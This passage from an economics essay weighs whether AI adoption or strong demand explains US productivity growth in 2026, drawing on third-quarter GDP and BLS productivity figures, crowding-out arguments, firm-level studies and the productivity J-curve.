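Progress in AI is therefore endogenous, and it probably depends heavily on expected sales of AI. This is narrower than Kaldor's claim about total spending. AI progress could continue through a general slump if some firms bought more AI to save on wages, as they do in CitriniResearch's scenario.

### Data centres against houses and factories

Krugman argues that the AI boom is already raising interest rates and crowding out other investment. Business investment in information technology and software has risen as a share of US GDP since early 2023, while all other investment has fallen. New data centres also compete with other industries for electricity and memory chips, which raises costs for car makers and others.

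Higher interest rates hurt builders far more than they hurt AI companies. The yearly cost of owning something is roughly the interest on its price plus the value it loses. If a chip loses a quarter of its value each year, a rise in the interest rate from 5 to 7 percent raises that cost from 30 to 32 percent of the price, a 7 percent increase. For a building that loses 2 percent a year, the same rise takes the cost from 7 to 9 percent, a 29 percent increase.

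This is evidence against a simple shortage of demand. If the economy had plenty of idle workers and machines, spending on data centres would put them to work, raise incomes and encourage other firms to invest. Krugman stresses that crowding out happens only near full employment, and he thinks the United States is close to it, with fairly low unemployment and high inflation. He adds that other investment rose during the technology boom of the 1990s because large inflows of foreign money helped to pay for it.

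The timing alone does not prove that AI is responsible, because the Federal Reserve had already raised interest rates sharply by 2023 to fight inflation, which would have reduced house building even without data centres. Crowding out today is also weak evidence about demand after the boom. Post-Keynesian theories allow for an economy that reaches its limits for a few years, and the danger in Fornaro and Wolf's model comes when investment fades.

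### The third quarter of 2026

Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports the first official estimates for July to September. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the previous quarter. Business investment grew at a 12.7 percent rate, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4 percent rate. Consumer spending grew at a 3.8 percent rate. Home building fell at a 3.3 percent rate, and imports of chips and other AI goods held down growth.

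In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, which covers most of the private economy, had grown at an annual rate of 3.6 percent. Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, raised this to 4.9 percent, the highest rate since 2020. The revision came almost entirely from output data that the Bureau of Economic Analysis updated on 25 November, so the 4.9 percent figure and the first estimate of GDP rest on different data.

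| Percent | Output, annual rate | Hours, annual rate | Productivity, annual rate | Productivity over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfarm business | 4.9 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Manufacturing | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Corporations outside finance | 9.7 | 0.7 | 8.9 | 5.0 |

An annual rate shows what would happen if one quarter's growth continued for a whole year. Productivity rose by about 1.2 percent between the second and third quarters. The 2.4 percent rise over the past year is a better guide, and is close to the 2.3 percent a year that the BLS reports for the period since late 2019. Productivity growth averaged 1.5 percent a year over the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019.

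Output rose in the third quarter but hours did not, as one would expect if AI were letting people do more in the same time. Higher demand can also produce these figures if firms already had idle staff to handle the extra orders.

Output grew by 2.6 percent over the year, while hours grew by only 0.2 percent. Firms with spare staff can meet extra orders for a few months without adding hours, but this is a less convincing explanation for a full year of growth. A shortage of workers might explain it better. Some firms may be buying AI because orders are strong and staff are hard to find, much as the busiest aircraft plants in Ilzetzki's study turned to better methods. Demand and AI would then each explain part of the growth.

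The labour share in the nonfarm business sector dropped to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is consistent with automation, but profits also tend to rise faster than wages in an upswing, so the drop is not conclusive evidence either. Real hourly pay rose 0.7 percent over the year and hours rose 0.2 percent, so workers' total real pay rose only about 0.9 percent, far less than consumer spending. Some of the spending must therefore have come from other income, borrowing or savings. Spending could weaken quickly if profits or share prices fell.

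### Gains in firms and gains in the country

Studies of particular jobs often find large gains from AI. *AI Paradox* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper, puts them at 15 to 60 percent and notes that they have not yet appeared in national statistics. According to the paper, the central problem for monetary policy is distinguishing structural change from ordinary weakness as it happens.

In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas lists several reasons for the gap. Researchers often show people how to use an AI tool and give them a task that suits it, whereas only 36 percent of workers in one survey felt properly trained. A programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review the code. Some studies find no gain at all. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers working on software they knew well took 19 percent longer when they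 could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster.

A firm may also gain by taking sales from its rivals. In field experiments that Imas describes, customer service chatbots raised sales by 16 percent. If some of the customers would otherwise have bought elsewhere, the country's output rose by less than the firm's.

Even real gains from AI can be hard to see in national productivity figures. One study in Imas's review covers more than 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024 and estimates that adopting AI raises labour productivity by 4 percent. If adopters produced half of all output, national productivity would be 2 percent higher, or 0.4 percentage points a year over five years. The BLS revised a single quarter's annualised growth by about three times that annual gain.

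The University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson adds a measurement problem. Companies that adopt a major new technology have to train staff and reorganise their work. This is an investment that will produce more later, but accountants treat it as a cost, so official statistics understate output at first. Later, firms benefit from the reorganisation, which the statistics never counted as an input, so measured productivity growth is too high. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. For earlier technologies, the first phase could last more than ten years.

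Syverson is cautious about crediting AI with the recent improvement in productivity growth. Growth rose from about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s to about 2.2 percent from mid-2022, when AI investment was still small, so AI is unlikely to have been the only initial cause. He also found that productivity growth had tended to speed up more in industries that used more AI, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The link was more than twice as strong without retail, where growth sped up sharply despite little use of AI, but Syverson warns against relying on a result that leaves out an industry that doesn't fit.

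Imas became more confident in March 2026, after revised official data showed faster productivity growth. The economist Jason Furman, previously a sceptic, also came to think that AI might be contributing. At the time, productivity had grown by 2.8 percent over the year to the end of 2025. Growth was slower over the year to the third quarter of 2026, at 2.4 percent, despite the remarkable summer.

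### What later figures could separate

The BLS will publish its first estimate of fourth-quarter productivity on 4 February 2027. If firms were mainly using spare staff, they should soon have to hire, or productivity should drop back when orders slow. If AI raised productivity, the gains should last even through a quarter of weak sales. Revisions are large, so economists will need several quarters of data to tell which explanation is right.

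Measures of TFP that correct for idle capacity would separate the effects of AI from those of demand better than output per hour does, because business investment has been growing at double-digit rates and part of the gain in output per hour may come from extra equipment. Figures by industry would also help, because a gain from using AI should be largest in information, finance and professional services, where adoption is highest. A general rise in demand should also lift productivity in restaurants, construction and other industries that use little AI.

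The clearest evidence would come if spending on data centres fell while firms kept using AI. If productivity growth held up, that would suggest that the technology was driving it, whereas a sudden drop would suggest that the investment boom had been inflating the figures.
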